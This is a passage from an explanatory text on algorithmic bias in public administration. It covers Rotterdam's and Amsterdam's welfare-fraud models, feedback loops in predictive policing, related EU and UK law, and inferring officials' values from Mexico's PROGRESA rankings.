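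The reporters measured how particular facts affected the scores by copying the data, changing those facts for everyone and running the model again. They counted people as flagged if their new scores would have been in the top tenth of the original scores.

| Comparison | How much more often the model flagged the first group |
|---|---|
| Poor Dutch and good Dutch | 2.2 times |
| Women and men | 1.25 times |
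| Mothers in financial difficulty and men with the opposite characteristics | Almost 3 times |
| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | More than 5 times |

Turkish speakers were an exception to the pattern, as they were less likely than average to have a high score in the original data. The city withheld the labels, so Braun and colleagues could not check whether the groups with higher scores had broken the rules more often.

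Rotterdam could justify unequal scores more easily if they were accurate. Its own evaluation found the model was 50 per cent better than choosing people at random. If this refers to breaches found per investigation, the model would raise the rate from 21 to about 32 per cent, and two-thirds of the people it flagged would have done nothing wrong. An outside expert the reporters consulted called its performance "essentially random guessing", which seems too harsh if that reading is right.

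WIRED reports that the city suspended the model in 2021, after auditors found that people could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data risked producing biased results. Officials had already changed the inputs four times. They accepted that language skills were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, and said no such model could be completely free of bias. They still defended its purpose, arguing that the law requires recipients to report changes in their circumstances and that the later the city discovers a change, the more unpleasant the result for the recipient.

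### Amsterdam's attempt to remove bias

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model for deciding which new welfare applications needed investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of cases and treat vulnerable groups fairly. The model used only 15 facts, none of which stated gender or nationality. But it also learned from past investigations, and the city admitted that the model's label, "investigation worthy", was open to interpretation.

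Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The table shows the original model's results by citizenship.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
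| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who should not have been | 25.9% | 43.9% |

On the third measure, the model was less fair to Dutch citizens. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of groundless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were 30 per cent more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged for investigation, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

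The city also measured its caseworkers by the same standard and found that they wrongly investigated women more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The model had learned from the caseworkers' investigations but was biased in the opposite direction on nationality. One possible explanation is bias reversal, if caseworkers had been investigating Dutch applicants on weaker grounds. Lighthouse Reports suggests another explanation, that caseworkers may have been too ready to label non-Dutch people as worth investigating.

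The city then reweighted the training data, which means it made some past cases count for more and others for less. In a standard version of this method, each case in group g with label y gets the weight

w(g, y) = P(g) · P(y) / P(g, y),

where P is a share of the training data. Suppose there are 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and the city labelled 40 of the Western ones and 60 of the non-Western ones as worth investigating. The 40 get a weight of 1.25 and the 60 a weight of 0.83, so each set counts as 50 people. The applicants whom the city cleared get the opposite adjustment. Nationality no longer predicts the label in the weighted data, so the model has less reason to use facts that act as proxies for it.

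After Amsterdam adjusted its weights in these directions, the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the original model had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighting widened that gap.

From June to August 2023, the city used the new model on every incoming application, this time with real consequences. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also led to more investigations, which were about as likely to find a problem as those caseworkers chose. Because the model had fully replaced the caseworkers, the city couldn't compare its bias with theirs over the same months. In late November the city announced it was shelving the project.

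### Why the correction failed on new applications

Reweighting removes the link between nationality and the label in one set of old files. It does not identify which labels were wrong, and it cannot guarantee equal error rates for later applicants. If the link is weaker among new applicants, the same correction is too strong and makes Dutch applicants look riskier than they are. The Amsterdam results fit this explanation but do not prove it. The pilot lasted only three months, so the results may also be partly due to chance.

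The model's scores were also too high for ordinary applicants. More than half of the cases in the training data had the label "investigation worthy", but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A model trained on data with too many positive cases overestimates everyone's risk. To correct for this, a developer can multiply the odds that the model gives by the ratio of the real odds to the odds in the training data:

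real odds = model's odds × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [t / (1 − t)],

where π is the true share of cases worth investigating and t is the share in the training data. Smart Check flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. If π is 7 per cent and t is 50 per cent, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a real chance of only about 9 per cent. (The calculation assumes that caseworkers flagged the right number of people, and that the cases in each category of the training data were typical.)

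Lighthouse Reports agrees that the cut-off was too low and says the city could easily have raised it. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of investigations, but would not necessarily have removed the new bias against Dutch applicants. Reweighting changed how much each investigated person counted in the training data, but it could not supply labels for people the city had never investigated.

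Mathematically, an imperfect model can't be equal on all these measures at once if the groups' true rates differ, but some measures can improve together. Flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants would have narrowed the gaps in the first two rows of the table above, though it would have widened the one in the third. Lighthouse Reports overstates the mathematical result when it argues that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another.

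Amsterdam did more than most agencies to find such problems. The city said in a public register of algorithms that it had analysed the model for bias before the pilot, that an employee would check the applications the model flagged, and that the pilot would show whether the method was better for residents. In the Pulitzer Center's summary of the pilot's outcome, the system was "still not fair and effective".

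### Approving people and suspecting them

Canada's rule against automatic refusals limits the harm a biased model can do, but doesn't make the model fair. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and the tool classifies 600 applications from group A as routine but only 200 from group B. Without the tool, officers would approve 97 per cent of the routine applications and 80 per cent of the rest.

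| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved without the tool | 902 | 834 |
| Approved with the tool, if officers still approve 80% of the rest | 920 | 840 |
| Approved with the tool, if officers approve only 75% of the rest | 900 | 800 |

In the middle row, both groups gain, but group A gains more and far fewer of its members wait for a full review. In the bottom row, officers have become slightly stricter with the applications the tool leaves to them, and group B loses 34 approvals while group A loses two. Canada tries to prevent this by not telling officers how the system classified an application. But an officer who receives a file without an eligibility approval can guess that the tool did not find it routine.

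A model that selects people for investigation does harm more directly, because when it wrongly selects someone, a person who did nothing wrong is investigated. Its mistakes are also harder to find. Canada could check its model by sending some routine applications to officers who don't know that the model has approved them. Rotterdam could learn what its model missed only by investigating people with low scores, which is intrusive. The city did this for the random sample that produced the 21 per cent figure, so that sample was probably the most reliable part of its training data.

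Canada has kept expanding its approval tools. In November 2025 it published an impact assessment for a model that decides eligibility for study permit extensions. A federal court ruled in 2024, in *Luk v. Canada*, that using algorithms or AI to process applications is not in itself procedurally unfair.

Since January 2023, the department has also used its Integrity Trends Analysis Tool to search past files for what it calls "historically adverse patterns" and to identify potentially high-risk applications from those patterns, starting with study permits. Officers may then investigate the risks that such systems flag, according to a government answer to Parliament published by openparliament.ca (2024). Like the models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam, the tool can't refuse anyone.

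Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that officers become more likely to look for reasons to refuse an application after a tool flags it. She cited internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each visitor-visa application. In thousands of refusal files, she had seen officers' notes mention a risk indicator only a handful of times. This may be because flags are rare or because officers seldom record them.

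## Predictive policing: when the model's output becomes its data

Rotterdam trained later versions of its fraud model partly on people whom earlier versions had selected. Predictive policing software can repeat this cycle every day. It predicts where crime will happen, officers go there, and the crimes they record become data for the next prediction. This feedback loop can widen an old disparity, or keep it the same size and stop new data from correcting it.

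### From recorded crime to a patrol map

Place-based systems divide a city into small areas and rank them by expected crime. PredPol, a widely studied American product, used only the type, place and time of past crimes. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its formula for the crime rate in area r at time t:

λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

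Here μᵣ is the area's usual rate, and the sum runs over crimes already recorded there, at times tᵢ. Each recorded crime raises the expected rate by an amount that depends on θ and ω, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω. The reasoning is that burglars return to streets they know and gangs retaliate. Seismologists use similar formulas for aftershocks.

The formula needs a list of crimes, but police have only the ones they recorded. Residents reported some of these, and officers discovered others on patrol. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, collects evidence that both kinds of record depend on what the police do. When New York's police changed their priorities in the 1990s, arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003. The arrests also moved from transit stations and tourist areas to public housing.

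Policing also affects how often residents report crime. A study of 26 large American cities found that a 10 per cent increase in officers per resident was associated with a 1.5 per cent rise in the reporting rate for household thefts. In Milwaukee, minority neighbourhoods made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude.

The label is therefore recorded crime, which resembles the searched-and-found label in the New York example. Police discover few crimes in an area they ignore, however many occur there.

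### An urn for two neighbourhoods

Ensign and colleagues study the loop in a very simple city, with one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn holds balls marked A or B, each standing for a crime record. Each day goes as follows.

1. Draw a ball at random and put it back. The officer patrols the neighbourhood marked on it.
2. The officer finds a crime with probability λ_A in A, or λ_B in B.
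3. If the officer finds a crime, add a ball marked with that neighbourhood. Otherwise leave the urn alone.

The aim is for each neighbourhood's share of patrols to equal its share of crime. The model makes this easy by assuming that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. For now, it leaves out crimes reported by residents.

If the urn holds n_A balls marked A and n_B marked B, the next find will be in B with probability

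n_B λ_B / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B).

Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each kind and patrols happen to find the first three crimes in B. The table compares two cases. In the first, a patrol finds crime 10 per cent of the time in either neighbourhood. In the second, the rate is 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B.

| Step | Balls (A, B) | Chance that the patrol goes to B | Chance that the next find is in B, equal rates | Chance that the next find is in B, 10% and 11% |
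|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Start | 1, 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 52.4% |
| 2. After one find in B | 1, 2 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 68.8% |
| 3. After two | 1, 3 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 76.7% |
| 4. After three | 1, 4 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 81.5% |

When A and B have equal rates, B's chance of the next find always equals its current share of patrols. On average, its share stays the same and does not drift back towards 50 per cent, because an officer who rarely visits A rarely finds anything there. The share eventually settles at a random value, and only the starting balls affect how likely each value is. From one ball of each kind, every value between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely. If earlier patrols favoured B and left it with 60 balls to A's 40, the share will usually settle between 50 and 70 per cent. More data does not correct this disparity, whereas the board in the parole model moved slowly towards its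 members' new view.

When the rates are unequal, B's chance of the next find is always higher than its share of patrols, so its share tends to grow. Ensign and colleagues prove that this loop amplifies the disparity until B eventually gets 100 per cent of patrols, although it has only 52.4 per cent of the crime.

"Eventually" can be a very long time. Ignoring luck, the number of B balls grows in proportion to the number of A balls raised to the power λ_B/λ_A, which is 1.1 here. Starting from 50 balls of each kind, B's share would be about 56 per cent after 1,000 finds, 61 per cent after 13,000 and 67 per cent after 150,000. A larger difference in crime speeds this up. So does discarding old records, as PredPol does, because each new find then counts for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland neighbourhoods with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave every ball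 a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each round. Within 1,000 days, nearly all patrols were going to the neighbourhood with more incidents, whose proportionate share was 56.7 per cent.

A police force that counted only the crimes it found would see nothing wrong with sending every patrol to B. In the example with rates of 10 and 11 per cent, an officer who always goes to B finds 11 crimes in 100 days, while one who divides the days in proportion to crime finds about 10.5. But when the officer always goes to B, its residents get all the police attention and A's get none. A better check is to compare each area's share of new discoveries with its share of patrols. If the shares match, the loop is preserving the present allocation. If the busier area's share of discoveries exceeds its share of patrols, its share of patrols will tend to grow.

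### Counting a discovery less where patrols go more

The correction follows from the same arithmetic. If the officer goes to A with probability p, the expected number of discoveries per day is pλ_A in A and (1 − p)λ_B in B. Unless p is one half, their ratio differs from the true ratio of crime rates. Ensign and colleagues therefore keep each discovery only with the probability that the officer would have gone to the other neighbourhood:

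records kept in A = pλ_A × (1 − p)

records kept in B = (1 − p)λ_B × p.

Both lines contain p(1 − p), which cancels, so their ratio is λ_A to λ_B for any p. In the urn, this means drawing a second ball after each find and adding a new ball only if the two draws differ.

Suppose both neighbourhoods have a rate of 10 per cent and the officer spends 900 of 1,000 days in A. The officer will make about 90 discoveries in A and ten in B. Keeping a tenth of the records from A and nine-tenths of those from B leaves nine for each. To keep every record, an analyst could instead divide each count by the neighbourhood's share of patrols, which gives 100 for each. Survey statisticians use the same weighting when some people were more likely than others to be sampled.

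A police force can filter its records this way before passing them to a vendor's software, without seeing the software's code. Ensign and colleagues tested the filter in 300 simulated one-year runs, using PredPol's published algorithm and Oakland data. Without the filter, the share of patrols varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right level. With it, the share was still noisy but fluctuated around the right level.

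The filter corrects for how often officers visit, but not for what they choose to record when they arrive. If officers record every minor offence in A and overlook half of those in B, equal crime will produce twice as many discoveries per visit in A. The corrected urn will then settle at two-thirds A, so the filter stops the runaway loop but the model still inherits the officers' double standard.

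### Why residents' reports weaken the loop without ending it

Residents can report a crime in A on a day when the officer is in B, so reports supply information that doesn't depend on the patrol. Suppose discoveries get a weight of w in the records and reports get 1 − w, and that both occur at the true crime rates. The share of B balls, y, settles where it equals B's share of new balls:

y = [wyλ_B + (1 − w)λ_B] / [wyλ_B + w(1 − y)λ_A + (1 − w)(λ_A + λ_B)].

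Solving this for different weights gives B's long-run share of patrols.

| Weight on discoveries, w | Crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B | Crime rates of 10% in A and 20% in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reports only) | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| 0.5 | 53.6% | 73.2% |
| 0.9 | 62.4% | 91.1% |
| 1 (discoveries only) | 100% | 100% |

The top row gives the right answers. At equal weights, the error is about one percentage point when the crime rates are close and more than six when one rate is double the other. Some error remains because discoveries still come only from where the patrol went. If the crime rates are equal, any weight on accurate reports eventually brings the share back to 50 per cent, so reports can undo a disparity that the loop would otherwise preserve.

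Ensign and colleagues point out that the feedback loop matters least when neighbourhoods have similar crime rates, which is also when a prediction is least useful. They recommend filtering the data on crimes that police discover, but not the data on crimes that residents report. This works in their model because they assume residents report crime equally well everywhere.

### Drug crime in Oakland

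The best-known evidence of a loop comes from a simulation in Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). They chose drug offences because health surveys offer a separate measure of drug use to compare with police records. They estimated how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland by combining a national survey of drug use with a computer-generated population that matched the city's residents.

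Estimated drug use was spread across Oakland roughly in line with population. But the drug arrests in police records were concentrated in two mostly non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as the rest of the city. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar across racial groups.

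The algorithm produced this result by copying a disparity already in the records. There was no loop yet, because the simulated patrols had not added anything to those records. To add a loop, Lum and Isaac increased recorded crime by 20 per cent wherever the algorithm sent patrols, and gave it the new records the next day. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that most crime would be in the areas it had already targeted.

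The second experiment shows how a disparity would grow if patrols found extra crime, but the 20 per cent figure was an assumption. The Markup (2021) also notes that the study did not use predictions the software had made for a police force.

PredPol objected that its predictions did not use drug offences or arrests (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021, *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*). Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data included reports of crime as well as arrests, and that any records would be skewed if police attention or residents' reporting varied across a city. Isaac added that a PredPol lobbyist, in emails to San Francisco's police, had listed drug crime among the offences the company could predict.

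These replies show that the risk was realistic for drug crime, but not that a loop would be as strong for burglary. Most burglary records begin with a victim's report, so under the urn model the loop should be much weaker.

### The randomised trial in Los Angeles

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) studied real patrols in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers received a daily map with 20 target areas, each 500 by 500 feet. Each day, they were randomly assigned a map made by either an algorithm or a crime analyst, and were not told which. The trial provided 510 usable days across the three divisions. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and the algorithm used crimes reported to the police.

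The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the target squares and days when analysts did, either across whole divisions (p = 0.70) or within the squares (p = 0.40). With p-values this high, chance alone would often produce differences as large as those observed. The total number of arrests in each division did not differ significantly either, but officers made far more arrests inside the algorithm's squares than inside the analysts'.

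| Division | Arrests in analysts' squares | Arrests in algorithm's squares | Arrests per 100 crimes, analysts | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood (adjusted for number of days) | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to the algorithm being better at picking places with crime. The figures support this, since arrests per recorded crime fell in Foothill and did not change significantly in the other two divisions.

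The trial is good evidence that switching from an analyst's map to this algorithm did not cause a large, immediate change in the racial make-up of arrests. It could easily have missed a moderate change inside the squares. In Southwest, Black people made up 70 per cent of those arrested in the analysts' squares and 76 per cent in the algorithm's. With so few arrests, that difference would have had to reach about 10 points to be statistically significant. The number of Black people arrested can also change even if their share of arrests does not. In Southwest, officers arrested 71 Black people in the analysts' squares and 158 in the algorithm's.

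The comparison also could not reveal a bias that both maps shared. If past policing had skewed the division's records, the analyst and the algorithm would have sent officers to the same over-recorded places, and the trial would have found no difference. Brantingham and colleagues accept that their results don't show whether the arrests were biased. They had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest, and only about 1.6 per cent of the department's contacts with the public lead to an arrest.

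The trial was also not suited to finding a feedback loop. Each division switched between the two maps at random from day to day, so whatever officers recorded on the algorithm's days could influence later maps of both kinds. Each division took part for less than eight months, and the researchers did not examine whether patrols became more concentrated over time. They warn that the results may not hold for systems that use data on arrests, or on offences that police can choose whether to pursue.

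Akpinar and colleagues describe the researchers as affiliated with PredPol. An earlier paper on the software's trials reported that the algorithm reduced crime, and several of its authors had a financial stake in the company, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*. A randomised trial of a different model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful reduction in crime.

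### Neighbourhoods that report less crime

Using only victims' reports would remove crimes discovered by patrols from the data, but victims do not report crime equally everywhere. Akpinar and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation of Bogotá, where a 2014 survey had asked about 10,000 residents whether they had been victims of crime and had told the police. Across districts, 5 to 18 per cent of residents had been victims, and 13 to 33 per cent of victims had reported the crime.

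The researchers simulated six years of crimes that matched these rates, then deleted the unreported ones. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on the remaining crimes and had it choose the 50 most dangerous square kilometres each day. Unlike a model trained on all the crimes, it did not put about the right number of hot spots in every district.

| District | Share of victims who reported | Predicted hot spots as a share of the true number |
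|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 13% | 20% |
| Kennedy | 28% | 126% |

Usaquén had the highest rate of victims in the city, yet the model gave it only a fifth of the hot spots it should have had. Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district with little reporting, needed 2.7 times as much crime as Kennedy before the model marked a place there as a hot spot. A simple moving average of past crimes produced similar errors, so the errors came more from the data than from PredPol's formula.

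A city that knew its reporting rates could divide each prediction by the rate for that district. Akpinar and colleagues tried this and found that most districts then got roughly the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong places. The adjustment scales the predictions for every grid square in a district equally, although by chance some squares have more unreported crime than others. A full correction would require separate surveys of hundreds of small areas. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing the crime records of similar places to find unusual ones, but cautions that such differences do not measure how much crime is missing.

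The simulated patrols in Bogotá never changed the data, so this disparity arises and persists without a feedback loop. Real patrols could widen or narrow it. If more police encourage residents to report crime, districts with many patrols will appear still more dangerous. If aggressive policing discourages people from calling, their district will appear safer and lose patrols, including some that victims there might want.

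It is also hard to predict which racial groups this would affect. Isaac cites research finding that non-white victims in the United States were less likely to report crimes, but Akpinar and colleagues cite a study in which victims reported 44 per cent of assaults where both people were Black, compared with 25 to 33 per cent for other racial pairings.

### Loops without predictive software

A police force that gives up predictive software may go back to hot-spot maps, which show where recent crimes were concentrated. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, tested whether this would avoid the feedback loop. They simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore using PredPol's algorithm, a hot-spot map based on the previous month, and one based on a longer history. Officers detected some of the crimes near them,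 and these went into the next day's data. In half of the eight scenarios, residents also reported 40 per cent of crimes.

All three methods concentrated patrols over time. PredPol detected the most crime on average in seven scenarios, and in five it had the smallest gap between the average numbers of officers sent to Black and white neighbourhoods. Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol might do worse over a longer period because its bias grew quickly. But the comparison depends on the measure, because in five scenarios the gap in officers grew fastest with the one-month map.

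In some scenarios of the Baltimore simulation, the feedback loop sent more officers to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of what Lum and Isaac found in Oakland. The loop sends more patrols to whichever places have more recorded crime at the start, regardless of who lives there. But the simulation treated the city's police records as a complete list of crimes. If police had over-recorded crime in Black neighbourhoods, the simulation would have counted the extra patrols there as a response to crime.

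### What police use and what the law bans

Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, where the company began, banned predictive policing the same year. PredPol changed its name to Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which took over parts of the business, sells a patrol-planning product called ResourceRouter, so place-based prediction has continued under other names.

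Other systems predict who will commit a crime. Chicago's police once kept a "heat list" of about 400 people an analysis had linked to possible violence. In 2013 a police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old on the list who had no record of violent crime, and warned him not to commit any offences. Lum and Isaac report that the analysis used location and arrest data, which makes it vulnerable to the same loop if officers watch the people on the list more closely.

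Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity. According to the European Commission's guidelines, predictions about places also generally fall outside the ban.

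Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence future inputs, or to reduce it as far as possible. This obligation was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July delayed it, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists law enforcement among those uses.

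The Act's list of high-risk police uses mainly covers assessments of people. A system that ranks streets using only the time and place of past crimes may therefore fall outside Article 15 as well as the ban, even though research on feedback loops is mostly about such systems.

Britain has no equivalent ban. Amnesty International UK reported in February 2025 that 32 British police forces had used place-based prediction and 11 had used tools that assess individuals. That April, the campaign group Statewatch revealed a Ministry of Justice project to predict who might commit murder; the ministry described the project as research. In June, the Green MP Siân Berry proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would have banned predictive policing, but the House of Commons did not adopt it.

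The British government is instead expanding police use of AI. In August 2025 it announced £4 million for prototypes of a map of England and Wales that would show where crime is likely to happen. The map would combine records from police, councils and social services, and the full system is due by 2030. In a white paper on police reform in January 2026, the government promised £115 million over three years for AI and automation, including a national centre for AI in policing.

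## Mexico's cash transfers: inferring what legislators and planners valued

The models described so far predict either what officials decided or what happened afterwards. A third kind is used to infer officials' aims from their past decisions. If the inference succeeds, an agency can keep those aims and look for decisions that serve them better.

In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tried to infer these values from PROGRESA, a programme Mexico's government launched in 1997 to pay cash to poor families. Payments averaged 197 pesos a month, then about $20, and depended on regular doctor's visits and school attendance. Within poor villages, officials ranked households by a poverty score based on traits such as family structure, occupation, housing materials and indigenous language.

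A decision model trained on this ranking would learn that indigenous households ranked high, but not why. Officials may have favoured indigenous households, or they may have valued everyone equally and prioritised the households that would gain most from the money.

### Two households and one grant

Suppose there is money for only one of two households. The grant would let household A, which is indigenous, spend 30 pesos more per person each month. Household B, which is not indigenous, would spend 15 pesos more. Officials pay A. If w_A and w_B are the weights they put on a peso of gain to each household, their choice implies

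30w_A > 15w_B,

so w_A is more than half of w_B. The officials may favour A, treat both households equally, or count A's gain for only 60 per cent as much as B's. If they had paid B, they would have had to value B's gain more than twice as much as A's.

The range narrows if we add a third household, C, that is also indigenous and would gain 20 pesos, but that officials rank below B. Then 20 times the indigenous weight is less than 15 times B's weight, so the indigenous weight is less than three-quarters of B's. If the officials ranked households consistently, they must have valued indigenous households' gains less than other households', even though an indigenous household tops the list.

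### How the method works on real data

The method needs an estimate of each household's gain, which PROGRESA's trial supplied. The government randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to start in 1998 and made the other 186 wait until 2000. Björkegren and colleagues compared similar households in the two sets of villages to estimate how the money affected different kinds of household. On average, the money raised consumption by about 16 per cent and slightly reduced young children's sick days, but had almost no effect on missed school days.

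They then wrote the value of paying household i as

ΔSᵢ = wᵢ (a + Σ bⱼ Δvᵢⱼ).

Here Δvᵢⱼ is the effect of the money on outcome j, such as consumption, and bⱼ is the weight on that outcome. The term a is the value of giving a household money regardless of its effects. The welfare weight, wᵢ, depends on the household's income and size, whether it is indigenous, and the age and education of its head.

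Real rankings contain inconsistencies, so the method allows for random error. The chance that household i ranks above household k is

1 / (1 + e^−(ΔSᵢ − ΔSₖ)).

The full calculation treats the ranking of 7,767 households as a series of choices, with the top household chosen from all of them, the second from those left, and so on. A computer searches for the weights that make the actual ranking most likely.

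The search also needs some facts that affect how much a household gains but not how much officials care about that household. Otherwise, favouritism alone could explain the ranking, with every bⱼ set to zero. Björkegren and colleagues used fine details of who lived in each household, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, and assumed that officials did not favour any household because of them.

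### What the ranking implied

The table shows how much each characteristic multiplies a household's priority or welfare weight. The last column comes from a 2023 survey in which the researchers asked 429 Mexican residents whom such a programme should favour.

| Characteristic | Priority in the original ranking | Welfare weight in the original ranking | Welfare weight in the 2003 ranking | Residents' welfare weight |
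|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 1.83 | 0.84 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Twice the income | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One more member | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Head ten years older | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| Head finished middle school | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.94 |

Indigenous households ranked high because they gained more. After the researchers allowed for this, the original ranking was consistent with officials valuing a gain to an indigenous household about a sixth less than the same gain to an otherwise similar non-indigenous household. But the evidence that officials put indigenous households at a disadvantage is weak. When the researchers measured consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, or used only the eligibility list, the weight on indigenous households was higher than that on other households. Even then, it was much smaller, relative to the other weights, than the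 ranking alone would suggest.

About 55 per cent of the programme's implied value came from paying households at all, 45 per cent from higher consumption and less than 1 per cent from health and schooling, although PROGRESA's documents listed children's health and education among its main aims. This doesn't show that officials were insincere, because families chose how to use the money, and for outcomes that families choose, the method measures only how far officials' valuation differed from the family's own. If officials valued schooling exactly as much as parents did, the method would give it a weight of zero.

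The weight on consumption was clearly positive, so the ranking implied that officials valued consumption more than families did. *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), a summary of the study, suggests that officials may have worried that parents were spending too little on their children.

### Changing the values changes who gets paid

Björkegren and colleagues also ran the calculation in reverse, starting with values and producing a ranking of households. In the two priority columns below, a positive number means that type of household moves up the ranking. The number of households paid stays the same.

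| Values behind the ranking | Priority for indigenous households | Priority for higher incomes | Consumption, compared with the original ranking | Missed school days per child per month | Sick days per child per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ranking | 0.61 | −0.24 | | 0.169 | 0.645 |
| Residents' values | 2.29 | −0.34 | +1.4% | 0.162 | 0.634 |
| Equal welfare weights | 1.99 | −0.18 | +1.6% | 0.169 | 0.649 |
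| Only consumption matters | 2.37 | −0.38 | +1.6% | 0.172 | 0.651 |
| Only schooling matters | −0.11 | 0.30 | −0.5% | 0.146 | 0.641 |
| Only health matters | −0.02 | 0.18 | −0.9% | 0.172 | 0.600 |

A planner who cared only about schooling would favour better-off households, while one who cared only about consumption would strongly favour indigenous and poorer ones. Switching between these goals changes average outcomes much less than it changes who receives the transfers. Even ranking households by schooling alone reduces missed school days by only about 14 per cent.

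A ranking based on residents' values would have produced slightly better averages than the original ranking on all three outcomes. Officials may have accepted lower averages to reach the households they most wanted to help, so the original ranking wasn't necessarily a mistake.

### How a model of aims could do better than the planners

When officials designed the poverty score, nobody had measured who would gain most from the payments. Suppose officials only wanted to reduce children's sick days, and put poorer households first because they believed cash would help those children most. The trial suggests they would have been wrong, since the health ranking slightly favours higher incomes. A decision model would preserve their belief along with the ranking, whereas a model of aims could keep the aim and replace the belief with the trial's results, reducing sick days by about 7 per cent.

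Removing noise can also make a model better than the people it copies, as in chess, but it can't correct a belief they all share. Separating people's aims from their beliefs could in principle correct such a belief.

The method assumes officials knew how much each household would gain, apart from random error. If officials wanted fewer sick days but misjudged whom the money would help, the results would wrongly indicate that they cared especially about the poor. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that mistaken beliefs can distort the results. They propose showing officials the implied values, so that officials who don't recognise these as their own can change the policy. This is sensible, but it relies on the officials, rather than the model, to identify the mistake.

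### The same choices fit many aims

The two-household example has the same ambiguity. If officials pay B, they may value B's gain more than twice as much as A's, or they may value both equally and wrongly believe that B would gain more.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function, R, which scores how good each action is by the person's own lights, and a planner, p, which turns those aims into behaviour. (Here a planner is a way of choosing, including its errors, and not an official.) An observer sees only the behaviour, π, and looks for a pair that satisfies

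p(R) = π.

For any R, some p fits the person's behaviour, because p can be a habit that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants. This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation doesn't help.

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. The table applies their argument to an official who ranks households.

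| How the official chooses | What the official wants |
|---|---|
| By habit, regardless of aims | Nothing |
| Always picks the best action | To produce exactly this ranking |
| Always picks the worst action | To avoid producing exactly this ranking |
| Tries to achieve the aim, with human biases | To reduce poverty |
| Does the reverse of the row above | To increase poverty |

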